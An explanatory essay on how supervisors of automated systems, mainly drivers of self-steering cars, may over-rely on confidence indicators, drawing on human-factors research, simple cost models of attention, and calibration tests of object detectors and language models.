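# Complacency toward the confidence indicator: do supervisors watch the signal instead of the task?

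## What a confidence indicator is, and how a supervisor can over-trust it

A confidence indicator is a display or signal that shows how sure an automated system is, or how near it is to the limit of what it can handle. Designers add one when a machine does most of the work but a person, the supervisor, must still watch it and step in when it fails. Cars that steer themselves are the familiar example, but autopilots, chemical plants and software that reads X-rays also need this kind of supervision. The indicator should help the supervisor decide when to look harder. However, supervisors may stop watching the road or the task and rely on the indicator instead, which is also automated and can fail too.

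*Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving-simulator study at the University of Iowa. The simulated car controlled its own speed and steering at 65 miles an hour on a rural interstate while the driver answered quiz questions on a tablet. A bar on the instrument panel showed how confident the system was that it could keep the car in its lane. In one event, the car drifted right onto the shoulder while the bar stayed full and green. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) raises the possibility that a real car could drift this way if it stopped detecting one edge of its lane and followed some other marking instead. The software would still have a line to follow, so its computed confidence would not necessarily drop.

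### Forms of indicator

The Iowa display is a typical example of the bar. Five seconds before the car reached its limit, the bar shrank and turned yellow, and the right-hand lane line vanished from the picture of the road. At the limit, the bar emptied and turned red, a red steering wheel replaced the road, and a sound signalled the driver to take over. The bar had only three levels, so it was strictly a stepped indicator, although Gaspar and colleagues call its feedback continuous. A truly continuous bar would move up and down with every change in the estimate. A percentage is the most explicit form of indicator. For example, software that reads an X-ray might mark a shadow as a tumour with 80% confidence.

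The last part of the Iowa display, the red wheel with its sound, is a takeover request, which is a signal for the driver to resume control. It is the coarsest kind of confidence indicator because it has only two states, and in the ordinary state the driver sees and hears nothing. Drivers whose car has no bar may therefore still have an indicator, so experiments that compare "bar" with "no bar" are often comparing two indicators.

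Production cars have mostly given drivers less information than a confidence indicator would. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) describes the dashboards of several models then on sale. Tesla and BMW drew the lane lines in colour when the car detected them and in grey or white when it did not. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey. These displays show whether the camera has found the lines, but a driver can easily take detection to mean that the car will stay between them. Carsten and Martens point out that cars often drive out of the lane while showing its markings as detected. They also mention a newer idea, a "health bar" for the car's technical reliability, but doubt that a failing system can usefully diagnose itself.

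A numerical confidence indicator is calibrated if the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that about 80% of the cases marked 80% turn out right. Writers on driving also call a driver's trust calibrated when it fits what the car can do. A car could have a well-calibrated indicator and a driver who trusts the car far too much or too little, or the reverse.

### What the supervisor still has to do

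How closely a driver must monitor an automated car depends on the kind of system, usually classified on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and catch any failure. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road within set conditions, and the driver must resume control when prompted.

Carsten and Martens call the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 "highly technical and highly tenuous". They doubt that ordinary drivers will understand it, and they ask how someone who has stopped monitoring is supposed to know what to do when the car requests a takeover. The distinction still matters for judging behaviour, because reading messages until the car requests a takeover is neglect at Level 2 but permitted by design at Level 3. If a Level 3 car then fails without making a request, nobody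 was monitoring it because the design did not require the driver to.

Complacency here means checking the raw information less often than the risks warrant, given what the supervisor could know. Raw information is whatever the supervisor could check directly, such as the road, the instruments or the X-ray image, as opposed to the indicator's summary of it. Looking away is not always complacent, because a driver who glances up less on an empty, well-marked motorway may be using her attention sensibly. Calling her complacent requires a standard for how often she should have looked, and that standard is hard to set. Supervisors who look away are often looking at a secondary task, which is anything other than supervision that they do meanwhile, such as a quiz on a tablet.

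In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance is acting because a warning has come, and reliance is doing nothing because none has. A driver complies when she grabs the wheel at the chime, and relies when she carries on with a quiz because no chime has sounded. Over-trust in a confidence indicator is mainly a matter of reliance. A confidence bar changes this reliance somewhat because it makes the absence of a warning visible. A driver whose car gives only takeover requests has just silence to go on, whereas one with a full green bar can look at it and feel that she has checked something.

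The distinction grew out of an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students had to detect a visual signal with the help of a two-state warning indicator. For some students, the indicator carried no valid information. They adjusted to this only partly and kept responding to its warnings until the end of the experiment. They found the indicator hardest to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. Students doing a detection task differ greatly from drivers on a motorway, but the result gives reason to doubt that people will learn from experience to disregard a bad indicator, particularly one that designers have built into the picture of the road.

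### Silent failure

The drift under a green bar is a silent failure, meaning that the automation fails while the indicator still reads normal and no warning comes. Mole and colleagues contrast it with a planned takeover, where the system detects its own limit and can warn the driver. They say the system may give no warning because it has malfunctioned, has reached a limit that its designers gave it no way to detect, or has misclassified or missed something on the road. In each case the fault impairs both the driving and the self-monitoring, so the indicator is least informative when the driver most needs it.

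A borderline case is a failure signalled only by a symbol on the panel while the driver is looking elsewhere. The failure is silent in effect, although strictly the indicator has worked and the driver has missed it. The car leaves the lane whether the driver misses the alert or the system gives none, but the remedies differ. A louder signal would help only the driver who missed the alert.

Good calibration does not eliminate silent failures. Suppose a car reports 99% confidence on each of a thousand stretches of road and handles 990 of them. The indicator is perfectly calibrated, but the car still fails on ten stretches while showing 99%. If the dashboard shows everything above 95% as a full green bar, the bar is full during all ten failures. How much harm they do depends on whether the driver is watching the road anyway.

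### Watching the indicator, or waiting for it to call

Two different habits are both called over-trust in a confidence indicator. One driver watches the indicator instead of the road. She often checks the confidence bar on the panel, and takes a full bar as proof that she doesn't need to look at the lane ahead. Another driver watches neither the indicator nor the road. He reads his messages and waits for the car to alert him.

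Carsten and Martens describe both habits but don't distinguish between them. They remark that a driver could notice the symbol's silent change from green to grey only by chance, or by constantly checking the display and not looking outside. An indicator like that almost requires the first habit. Elsewhere they describe the second, saying that users will probably assume a system works well once it is on and that a warning will come if it does not. These are expert judgements about dashboard designs, and neither is based on eye-tracking data.

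The two habits predict different eye movements. Suppose one group of drivers has a bar and another has the same car without it. If the bar leads drivers to watch it, the first group should look more at the panel and less at the road, and may do no more of the secondary task than the second group. If the bar encourages waiting, the first group should spend more time on the secondary task and less time looking at the road, and should rarely look at the panel. Many measures cannot distinguish these patterns. For instance, when Gaspar and colleagues recorded where drivers were looking at the moment of a takeover request, they counted both a look at the instrument panel and a look at the road as "up".

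An experimenter can also separate the two habits by choosing the right events during the drive. If the bar drops to yellow silently, a driver who watches it will notice, but one who waits for a chime will not. A chime alerts both, though the driver who was waiting has more to catch up on. If the car drifts while the bar stays green, both will probably miss it. A missed silent failure, however dramatic, is therefore poor evidence of which habit caused the miss. It is also poor evidence that the indicator caused it, unless drivers without the indicator did better.

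Projecting the bar onto the windscreen shortens the time that eyes spend off the road, as Carsten and Martens note of head-up displays. This might help a driver who watches the bar, but not one who is reading messages. A sound would reach the second driver, but each chime that comes in time also gives him more reason to wait for the next one.

### Where the worry comes from

The problem is older than self-steering cars. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum on airline cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) observed that alerting and warning systems "are forms of automation also", because they do the work of monitoring. They asked under what conditions operators come to use these systems as primary devices instead of backups, and whether that is sound practice. They listed these as research questions and gave no evidence that crews used warning systems this way.

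Two other questions on their lists bear on confidence indicators. The aviation industry was then moving towards "smart" alarms that would suppress obvious errors and rank the rest by importance. Wiener and Curry wondered whether the logic would become too complicated for crews to check, and whether crews would then over-rely on it. They also suspected that equipment of middling reliability might be the most insidious kind. People expect very unreliable equipment to fail and stay practised at coping, and they seldom have to step in when equipment is very reliable. Equipment in between can seem highly reliable and then fail when the operator is unprepared. They meant automatic equipment in general, but an indicator that catches most failures and misses some seems to fit the description well.

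A confidence indicator goes a step beyond the alarms they had in mind, because the computer monitors itself. In their scheme, the pilot monitors the computer when control is automated, and the computer monitors the pilot when monitoring is automated. The closest example in the memorandum is an inertial navigation system that tracked its own accuracy while it aligned before take-off. One crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one, and neither the system nor the crew detected the mistake until the aircraft was in the air.

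In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, reached the same problem through vigilance research. That research had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. People therefore cannot watch for rare faults, and an automatic alarm with a sound has to do it for them. This, she wrote, "raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". Operators will not notice, because they stop monitoring the automatic system effectively after it has worked well for a long time.

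Bainbridge did not think more equipment would solve the problem. She accepted that an operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but each added layer raises the same question about itself. A display of target values next to actual ones would help an operator who looked at it, but operators will not look at a screen when the chance of a failure is very low. This conflicts with the picture of a driver with her eyes fixed on the bar. If Bainbridge is right, drivers will eventually stop watching a bar that is nearly always green and wait for it to change instead.

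Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. Any indicator has to overcome this problem. Wiener and Curry had complained of autopilots that disengaged so gently that crews did not notice, and Bainbridge cited them in concluding that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

### The case for showing confidence

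A working confidence indicator is one attempt to make failure obvious. Its advocates and critics both start from the fact that people over-trust automation that shows them nothing about its limits. Wiener and Curry quote a letter from a flight training manager who saw "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. His airline doubled their allotted en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707. The letter is one man's account, but studies on the road and in simulators point the same way. Carsten and Martens cite a study in which drivers did up to three times more non-driving activity with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, and a review that found drivers spent 30 to 70% less time with their eyes on the road under highly automated driving. On test tracks, some people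 fell asleep even after hearing that the system might fail. In an earlier simulator experiment by Carsten and others, people with experience of hands-off lane keeping chose to watch a video for 43% of their motorway driving. Carsten and Martens treat all of this as an effect of automation, which can occur without a confidence display.

A confidence indicator seems a natural remedy because it can show when the system is likely to fail and give the driver a reason to look up at that moment. A general warning that the system may fail has little effect on a driver who has just watched it succeed for an hour. Gaspar and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which accurate feedback about reliability led to more appropriate trust. In one of them, a face with an uncertain expression appeared whenever the automation's confidence fell, and drivers who saw it were more likely to recognise that the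 system could fail. Other work they cite found that information about uncertainty drew drivers' attention from the secondary task back to driving.

Their questionnaire partly fits this case. Drivers who had only the green icon and the takeover request reported more comfort and trust than drivers who also had the bar, though the car failed equally often for both groups. Part of that gap may come from false alarms, which cause distrust of the indicator, the opposite problem to over-trust. The bar dipped four times when nothing was wrong, while drivers without it saw no false alarms.

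The argument assumes that the feedback is accurate, but a driver cannot tell from the bar alone whether it is accurate at a given moment. More detail does not obviously help. Carsten and Martens describe Tesla's display, which showed the surrounding vehicles and lane markings that the car had detected. They thought it better suited to building trust than to keeping a Level 2 driver ready to intervene, because it took her eyes off the road for longer and she could only infer what the car had failed to detect. She has to look at the road to find a lorry that is missing from the display.

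## Theory: when checking less is reasonable and when it is complacency

A driver cannot watch the road all the time, because she also has to check her mirrors and speedometer, and her mind can wander even when her eyes are on the road. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester, draws on psychology and neuroscience to argue that nobody can stay perfectly vigilant. Every supervisor therefore leaves each source of information unwatched some of the time, and some failures begin during those times.

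### What a missed failure proves

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to the usual talk of complacency, partly in work with Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba. They argue that a good supervisor samples each source only as often as its risk warrants, and so will still miss some failures. A missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the supervisor also checked the source less often than its risk warranted.

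A bank of dials illustrates the idea of an optimal sampling rate. If a needle takes ten seconds to swing up and back, a standard result in signal theory implies that roughly two looks per swing are enough to follow it. If the swing takes a minute, about two looks a minute are enough, and any more would take time from the other dials. A sensible supervisor will also look more often at a dial that warns of an explosion than at one that warns of a spoiled batch, and will return sooner to a needle that was near its limit when she last saw it.

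Suppose a car that loses its lane takes four seconds to reach the shoulder, and the driver, who must also watch her mirrors and other traffic, can look at the lane markings only once every six seconds. Even a conscientious driver will catch only about two-thirds of these failures, and a careless one may catch one by luck. Whether a driver catches a particular failure is therefore weak evidence of how well she was monitoring.

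*Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the fault might lie in the design instead. Any operator will miss failures on a control panel with more fast-moving dials than one person can follow.

Investigators nevertheless use the word freely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005 and assigned the factor "complacency and over familiarity" to 75% of them. Aerossurance cautions that this figure depends on consistent coding and that the word may have been a convenient label. In some cases, there is evidence of complacency beyond the outcome. Before a near miss close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its work site along a line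 still open to trains, without incident, and assumed after lunch that it could safely do so again. The workers agreed that complacency was a factor, and they could have known that one walk without incident was little evidence that the next would be safe.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, would drop the label "complacency" and ask whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they chose to tolerate it. This distinction is useful for confidence indicators because two drivers' eye movements could be identical for different reasons. One believes that her car warns her of nearly every failure, and looks up as often as that belief would justify. The other knows that his car warns him of few, and reads his messages anyway. He is complacent, but she is complacent only if she could have known that her belief was wrong.

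### How much looking an indicator makes unnecessary

Suppose the automation fails f times an hour, and the indicator announces a share s of those failures in time for the supervisor to act. She will hear about the announced failures whether or not she is looking, so an unprompted look helps only if it finds one of the others, which occur (1 - s)f times an hour. The value of looking unprompted is therefore proportional to 1 - s. If s is 0.9, a look is worth a tenth of what it would be worth without the indicator, but it takes the same time and effort. It is then rational for her to check somewhat less often.

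How large the reduction should be depends on how a failure does its damage. In a chemical plant, a leak might do harm steadily until someone notices it. Let each look cost c, let an unnoticed failure cost k per hour, and let the supervisor look every T hours. A failure then goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total hourly cost is

c/T + kfT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/kf). With an indicator, (1 - s)f replaces f, and the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 - s). For s = 0.9 that is about 3.2, so the supervisor should make roughly a third as many looks as before. She should not cut them to a tenth, because the longer gaps leave more damage for each look to prevent.

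Driving is closer to a case with a deadline. The car reaches the shoulder D hours after the failure begins, and a look after that is useless. Call the loss from a missed failure L. A driver who looks at intervals longer than D catches a fraction D/T of unannounced failures, and her hourly cost is

c/T + (1 - s)fL(1 - D/T)

If (1 - s)fLD is greater than c, this cost keeps falling as she looks more often, until the interval between looks is D. Looking more often than that gains nothing. If (1 - s)fLD is less than c, she does best not to look at all. She should therefore respond to the indicator either by looking as often as before or by not looking at all, and never by looking somewhat less often. Because a crash is so much worse than the effort of a glance, the case for continuing to look is strong unless silent failures are extremely rare.

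Both models are deliberately crude. They assume that looks are evenly spaced and that the supervisor notices whatever she looks at, and they ignore the mirrors. They still show that "look less because the indicator is good" can be sound advice in a control room and bad advice in a car, even when s is the same.

A deadline may also help explain an otherwise odd result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The paper modelled how efficiently people could divide their attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. The paper describes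 this improvement as inconsistent with complacency. That inference seems fair if complacency grows with exposure to reliable equipment. It is weaker if people were learning the other tasks at the same time, since they could have become more efficient overall and still looked too seldom at the automated one.

### Where the attention goes

Optimal sampling gives a standard but does not explain why people depart from it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, offers an explanation based on attention. Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency separately from automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's advice without checking it adequately. Parasuraman and Manzey compared the mental processes behind the two and proposed a single model for both.

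On their account, complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones, which nobody else is doing, draw attention away from the automated one. They accept that this may be a rational strategy, particularly when the automation is very reliable, but the person may notice the automation's errors late or not at all. A confidence indicator fits this account because it gives the supervisor another reason to treat the automated task as taken care of and attend to the quiz or the messages instead.

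The account predicts little complacency in a driver who has nothing else to do, so an experiment without a secondary task could miss the effect entirely. Eye-tracking can also miss part of it, since a driver may look at the road while thinking about the last message. The experiment's payoffs matter too, because a simulated crash injures nobody. If each quiz answer earns points and a crash loses few, a participant who ignores the road may be responding sensibly to those payoffs. Her behaviour would then be weak evidence of how she would drive on a real motorway.

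Moray's argument is therefore easy to combine with the attentional account, which helps to explain why the road received less attention than it should have by Moray's standard. The main disagreement is over the word "complacency", which Moray uses only for looking too little and much of the experimental literature uses for any decline in monitoring.

### What a supervisor should infer from silence

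Meyer approached the same problem by starting with the indicator. He first considered how a person should respond to a warning system given how informative its signals are, then turned to the features of the task and the person that also affect the response. Compliance with a warning should depend on the probability that the warning is true (the indicator's positive predictive value), and reliance on the indicator when it gives no warning should depend on the probability that all is well (its negative predictive value).

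Whether checking less is reasonable or complacent depends on how common failures are. Imagine a car that fails in one minute out of every thousand, with an indicator that warns of 90% of failures and gives no false alarms. The chance of a failure in a minute without a warning is about 1 in 10,000. If the indicator warns of only 30% of failures, the chance is about 7 in 10,000. Failures without a warning are then seven times as frequent, but more than 99.9% of minutes without a warning are still free of failures, so the driver would have to drive for a very long time to notice the difference.

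False alarms mostly lower the chance that a warning is true. If the better indicator also gives a false warning in one ordinary minute out of every hundred, only about 8% of its warnings are true, but its silence is almost as reliable as before. A rational driver would take the warnings less seriously and rely on silence as much as ever. Real people do not separate the two so cleanly, and false alarms can also make them rely less on silence. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* found that students made less than the best use of valid warnings too, so the problem is not confined to bad indicators.

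This complicates any attempt to reduce over-reliance by improving the indicator. Removing false alarms makes the warnings more believable, but it may also make supervisors more willing to assume that all is well when there is no warning. If the indicator still flags the same share of failures, they have no better reason to assume this than before.

### A worked example

We can compare an indicator's benefit and harm in one calculation. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

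A supervisor who catches a share h = 0.6 of failures without an indicator misses four out of ten. Suppose she then gets an indicator that flags a share s = 0.9 of failures. She catches flagged failures with probability w = 0.95, but because she has come to depend on the indicator, she catches unflagged ones with probability m = 0.1. Out of ten failures, she now misses an average of 0.45 of the nine that are flagged and 0.9 of the one that is not. That totals 1.35, about a third of what she missed before, even though she has become much worse at catching failures by herself.

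In general, she catches a share sw + (1 - s)m of failures with the indicator and h without it. The indicator reduces the number of misses only if

s > (h - m)/(w - m)

With these numbers, the break-even point is 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59. Suppose new conditions, such as faded markings or unfamiliar roads, cut s to 0.3 while her habits stay the same. She then misses 0.15 of the three announced failures and 6.3 of the seven silent ones, a total of 6.45, which is more than she would miss with no indicator.

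Much depends on m, which measures how well she still monitors unprompted. The table keeps everything else fixed and compares three values.

| Share of silent failures caught (m) | Break-even s | Missed out of 10 at s = 0.9 | Missed out of 10 at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (as good as without the indicator) | 0 | 0.85 | 2.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 6.45 |

While the indicator works well, the decline in checking from 0.6 to 0.1 means that supervisors miss only five more failures in every hundred. When s falls to 0.3, the same decline means they miss 35 more. An organisation that tracked accidents while the indicator worked well would see a clear improvement and very little sign that its supervisors were checking less.

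The count also treats all failures as equally severe, but the failures that the indicator misses may be the strange ones, and therefore the worst. If each silent failure does 10 units of harm and each announced one does 1, the person without an indicator suffers 7.6 units from the original ten failures: 3.6 from the nine that an indicator would have announced, and 4 from the one it would not. With the indicator, she suffers 0.45 units from the nine and 9 from the one, or 9.45 in total, so she comes to more harm even though she misses fewer failures. In this example, the indicator increases total harm once a silent failure is more than 6.3 times as harmful as an announced one.

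The calculation also leaves out some benefits of the indicator. A supervisor who spends less time looking gets other work done, and a well-rested one may respond better to warnings. False alarms are left out too, and they would count against the indicator.

### Why supervisors rarely learn how much the indicator misses

All of this would be less troubling if people could learn s and adjust. They see every warning, but they see a silent failure only if they happen to be looking or if it does visible damage. Many silent failures meet neither condition. For example, a car may drift towards the shoulder while the driver is reading, then detect the lane marking again and return to its lane.

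A driver who estimates s from the failures she knows about will overestimate it, because she counts all the announced failures but only a share m of the silent ones. Her estimate is s/(s + (1 - s)m). If the true s is 0.3 and she catches a tenth of silent failures, she will conclude that the indicator announces about 81% of failures. If she had kept catching 60% of the silent ones, her estimate would have been about 42%. Checking less therefore makes the indicator look more reliable, which gives her less reason to check.

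Even a driver who notices everything would learn slowly how reliable the indicator is. If her car fails once a month, a year gives her only twelve failures to judge by, and an indicator that signals just 78% of failures would still catch all twelve about one time in twenty. The reliability she learns on one type of road also may not hold on another.

A supervisor who notices a silent failure should learn from it, and for a short time she seems to. In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) had students in a driving simulator experience a missed braking alert. The students became more vigilant afterward, but their ratings of trust in the alerts recovered within a few trials. The researchers concluded that it would be unwise to rely on one missed alert to keep drivers watchful.

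The same paper includes a computer model of how a driver's state of mind changes, which assumes a similar pattern. After some number of events, say ten or twenty, that the car handles perfectly, the modelled driver moves one step from vigilance towards complete faith in the automation. When the car ahead comes alarmingly close, she moves one step back towards vigilance. The rules are assumptions, but unlike the arithmetic of learning, they reflect that the driver responds to how events feel, and a silent failure that she never notices feels the same as a success.

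We therefore often can't easily tell whether a supervisor who over-trusts her indicator is complacent in the strict sense. If the manufacturer has measured s and told her that it is low, she could have known that she was trusting the indicator too much. If nobody has told her, her own experience will probably mislead her, and Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming the operator is a strong one.

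### Comparing people with and without the indicator

The worry about confidence indicators is that people catch a smaller share of silent failures with an indicator (m in the worked example) than they would without one. Testing this requires two groups that supervise the same automation and do the same secondary task, one with the indicator and one without. Both groups then face the same failure, and the indicator stays normal throughout. If the group with the indicator catches fewer of these failures or catches them later, the indicator has made unprompted monitoring worse.

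People with and without the indicator have to be compared on the same failures, because indicators may tend to miss the ones that are hard to catch. A person without the indicator might catch 60% of all failures but only 20% of those that leave an indicator reading normal. If people with the indicator also catch 20% of those, the indicator has not made their monitoring worse, even though 20% is well below 60%.

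The groups also need time to form habits, since a driver who has had the indicator for five minutes has little reason to depend on it yet. The first silent failure is the most informative, because it alerts people to the possibility of a second. Each participant therefore supplies only one good observation, so the groups must be fairly large. An experimenter would need about 40 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%. A takeover request is itself an indicator, so comparing against a group that still receives one measures only what a bar adds to it.

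Inagaki and colleagues made roughly this comparison within the same 20 drivers. On average, the drivers took 1.62 seconds to brake for a rapidly slowing car before they had any alert, 1.29 seconds with a working one, and 2.63 seconds when it failed to sound. They were about a second slower when the alert failed than when they had none, as we would expect if they had come to rely on it. However, the trials without an alert always came first, so by the time the alert failed the drivers had also used the cruise control for longer and may have come to trust that too. A separate group that drove the whole session without alerts would have shown how much of the delay came from the alert.

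The comparison cannot show that anyone was complacent, because it may be reasonable for supervisors to catch somewhat fewer failures unprompted in exchange for catching those the indicator flags. Judging whether it was reasonable also requires s, the harm done by each kind of failure, and some idea of what the supervisors had been told.

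## Engineering tests: how a machine's confidence can be wrong without showing it

An indicator's value depends heavily on s, the share of failures it signals in time. A driver has little chance of learning s from experience, but engineers can investigate it by running the software on recorded images that people have labelled and comparing its confidence with its actual success. Few of these tests measure s itself. Most measure calibration or count the objects the software misses, and both calibration and the miss count tend to get worse when the weather or the place changes.

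### From the camera to the display

Suppose a car's confidence bar shows how well the car can detect pedestrians and other vehicles. A camera takes a picture. A neural network, a program trained on many labelled pictures, picks out regions that might contain an object and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every region that scores below a threshold, perhaps 0.5. It sends the rest to the part that steers and brakes, and turns their scores into the length of the bar.

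Each step can go wrong without the bar showing it. Mud on the lens can blur a pedestrian into the background, so the network receives what looks like an empty road. The network can also miss a pedestrian who is plainly visible. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) divides a typical detector's work into four successive stages, and a fault in any of them is enough to make it miss the object. A wrong answer can still get a high score, which is why the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) advises against using raw scores to detect failures. The summary can also hide a low score. If the bar shows an average, nine cars scored at 0.98 and one pedestrian at 0.5 give 0.93, and the bar looks nearly full.

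A confidence threshold chosen in one set of conditions may not work in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested a standard detector on road photographs, with a target of missing at most 20% of objects. With a threshold that met this target on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Lower thresholds for night pictures brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture. Fog was easier to correct for, adding a few false alarms per picture, but the car would have to detect the fog, and the team's attempts to do this from the camera failed. The project is unfinished and covers only one detector, trained on everyday photographs, so a detector built for driving might do better.

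The available measures of uncertainty correlate only loosely with a detector's errors, so no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) address this problem by combining two such measures. They recognised 36 to 60% more failures than conventional approaches did, a useful gain that does not fully solve the problem.

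### High scores on unfamiliar inputs

A network can give a high score to something quite unlike its training data because the score measures how strongly the evidence points one way. In a simple case, the network adds up the evidence for and against "person" and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of 4 becomes 0.98. An unfamiliar input can also have an extreme total. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common class of networks gives high confidence almost everywhere far from its training data.

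Researchers usually measure how wrong a machine's confidence is with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a program for reading digits had a calibration error of about 1.5 percentage points on the collections of digits it had learned from and about 16 on a new collection, even though the researchers had calibrated it on the familiar digits.

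*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors for driving, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It tested them on ordinary recordings from city streets, then on the same recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption, each at three levels of severity. It also tried several ways of correcting the detectors' confidence scores. Those in the table replace each score with one that fits the detector's record on a separate set of familiar recordings. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

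| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One for all object types | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Separate for each object type | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Separate, and adjusted for unfamiliarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Separate corrections help a great deal, and they still help on corrupted data. But the remaining error is more than twice as large on corrupted data as on uncorrupted data with the camera, and nearly four times as large with lidar. An engineer who tested the corrected detector only on familiar recordings would expect a much better indicator than the driver would get in a snowstorm.

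The last row shows the team's own method, which also accounts for how closely each detection resembles those in the training data. It hardly improves on separate corrections here, but it helped more when the team calibrated on Boston and tested on Singapore, a real change of place rather than artificial corruption. The camera's error there was 10.1 points uncorrected, 5.1 with separate corrections and 3.6 with the new method. On a stricter measure, which also penalises a detection for being in the wrong position, the best corrected camera results were still about 22 points on both familiar and corrupted recordings.

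Corrections to a machine's confidence work best when engineers have labelled examples from the new conditions, and a car entering unfamiliar weather has none. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult. It adds that the errors can vary with the type of object, its size and its place in the picture.

This variation matters because a good average can conceal it. Suppose the indicator shows 95% on 1,000 stretches of road and the car handles 950 of them. The indicator's calibration error is then zero. But if 20 of those stretches have worn markings, the car might handle only 2 of them and 948 of the other 980. The indicator would then be slightly too cautious on ordinary roads and far too confident on every stretch with worn markings. The table gives a real example of the same problem. Its figures count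 every object type equally, however rare, and by that standard a single correction barely improves the camera, because it mostly fits the common types and leaves the rare ones wrong.

### Language models that state their confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can state their confidence in an answer as a percentage. Without special training, that percentage may have very little to do with whether the answer is right. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) includes a small model that got about 14% of maths questions right. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 77 points, which implies that it typically stated a confidence of around 90%.

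Larger models do better, though not uniformly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an average of 0.1875. Five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, largely because it was overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The score also rewards getting more answers right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration, but the results show that overconfidence is not inevitable.

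An average can also hide calibration errors that vary with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If a test mixes hard and easy questions, these errors partly cancel in the overall figure. A user who relies on stated confidence to decide which answers to check would miss wrong answers mainly on the hard questions, where they are most common.

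Several methods improve calibration on familiar questions, and some of the improvement remains when the subject or language changes. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the error after a change of language was 8 points with recalibration, compared with 14 for the model's raw probabilities. But one variant that did well on familiar questions did worse than the raw probabilities on different maths problems. *CALIBER* (2026), which cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for the general problem, describes a model trained on maths to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The model was also better calibrated on two unfamiliar sets of questions, though still visibly off. Another training method, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), improved calibration across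 16 benchmarks.

Part of the problem may lie in how the machine displays its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of whether the answer was right, but whose stated percentages were almost unrelated to that signal. The researchers reduced the error considerably by reading the internal signal and pushing the stated number towards it. This is encouraging because repairing a poor display is easier than supplying information the machine never had.

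### Objects that receive no score

A detector's calibration error covers only the objects it reports. Suppose a car passes 500 pedestrians and its detector reports 200, each with 90% confidence, and 180 of those reports are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated, although it has missed 320 people. Those people have no confidence scores, so missing them does not shorten the confidence bar.

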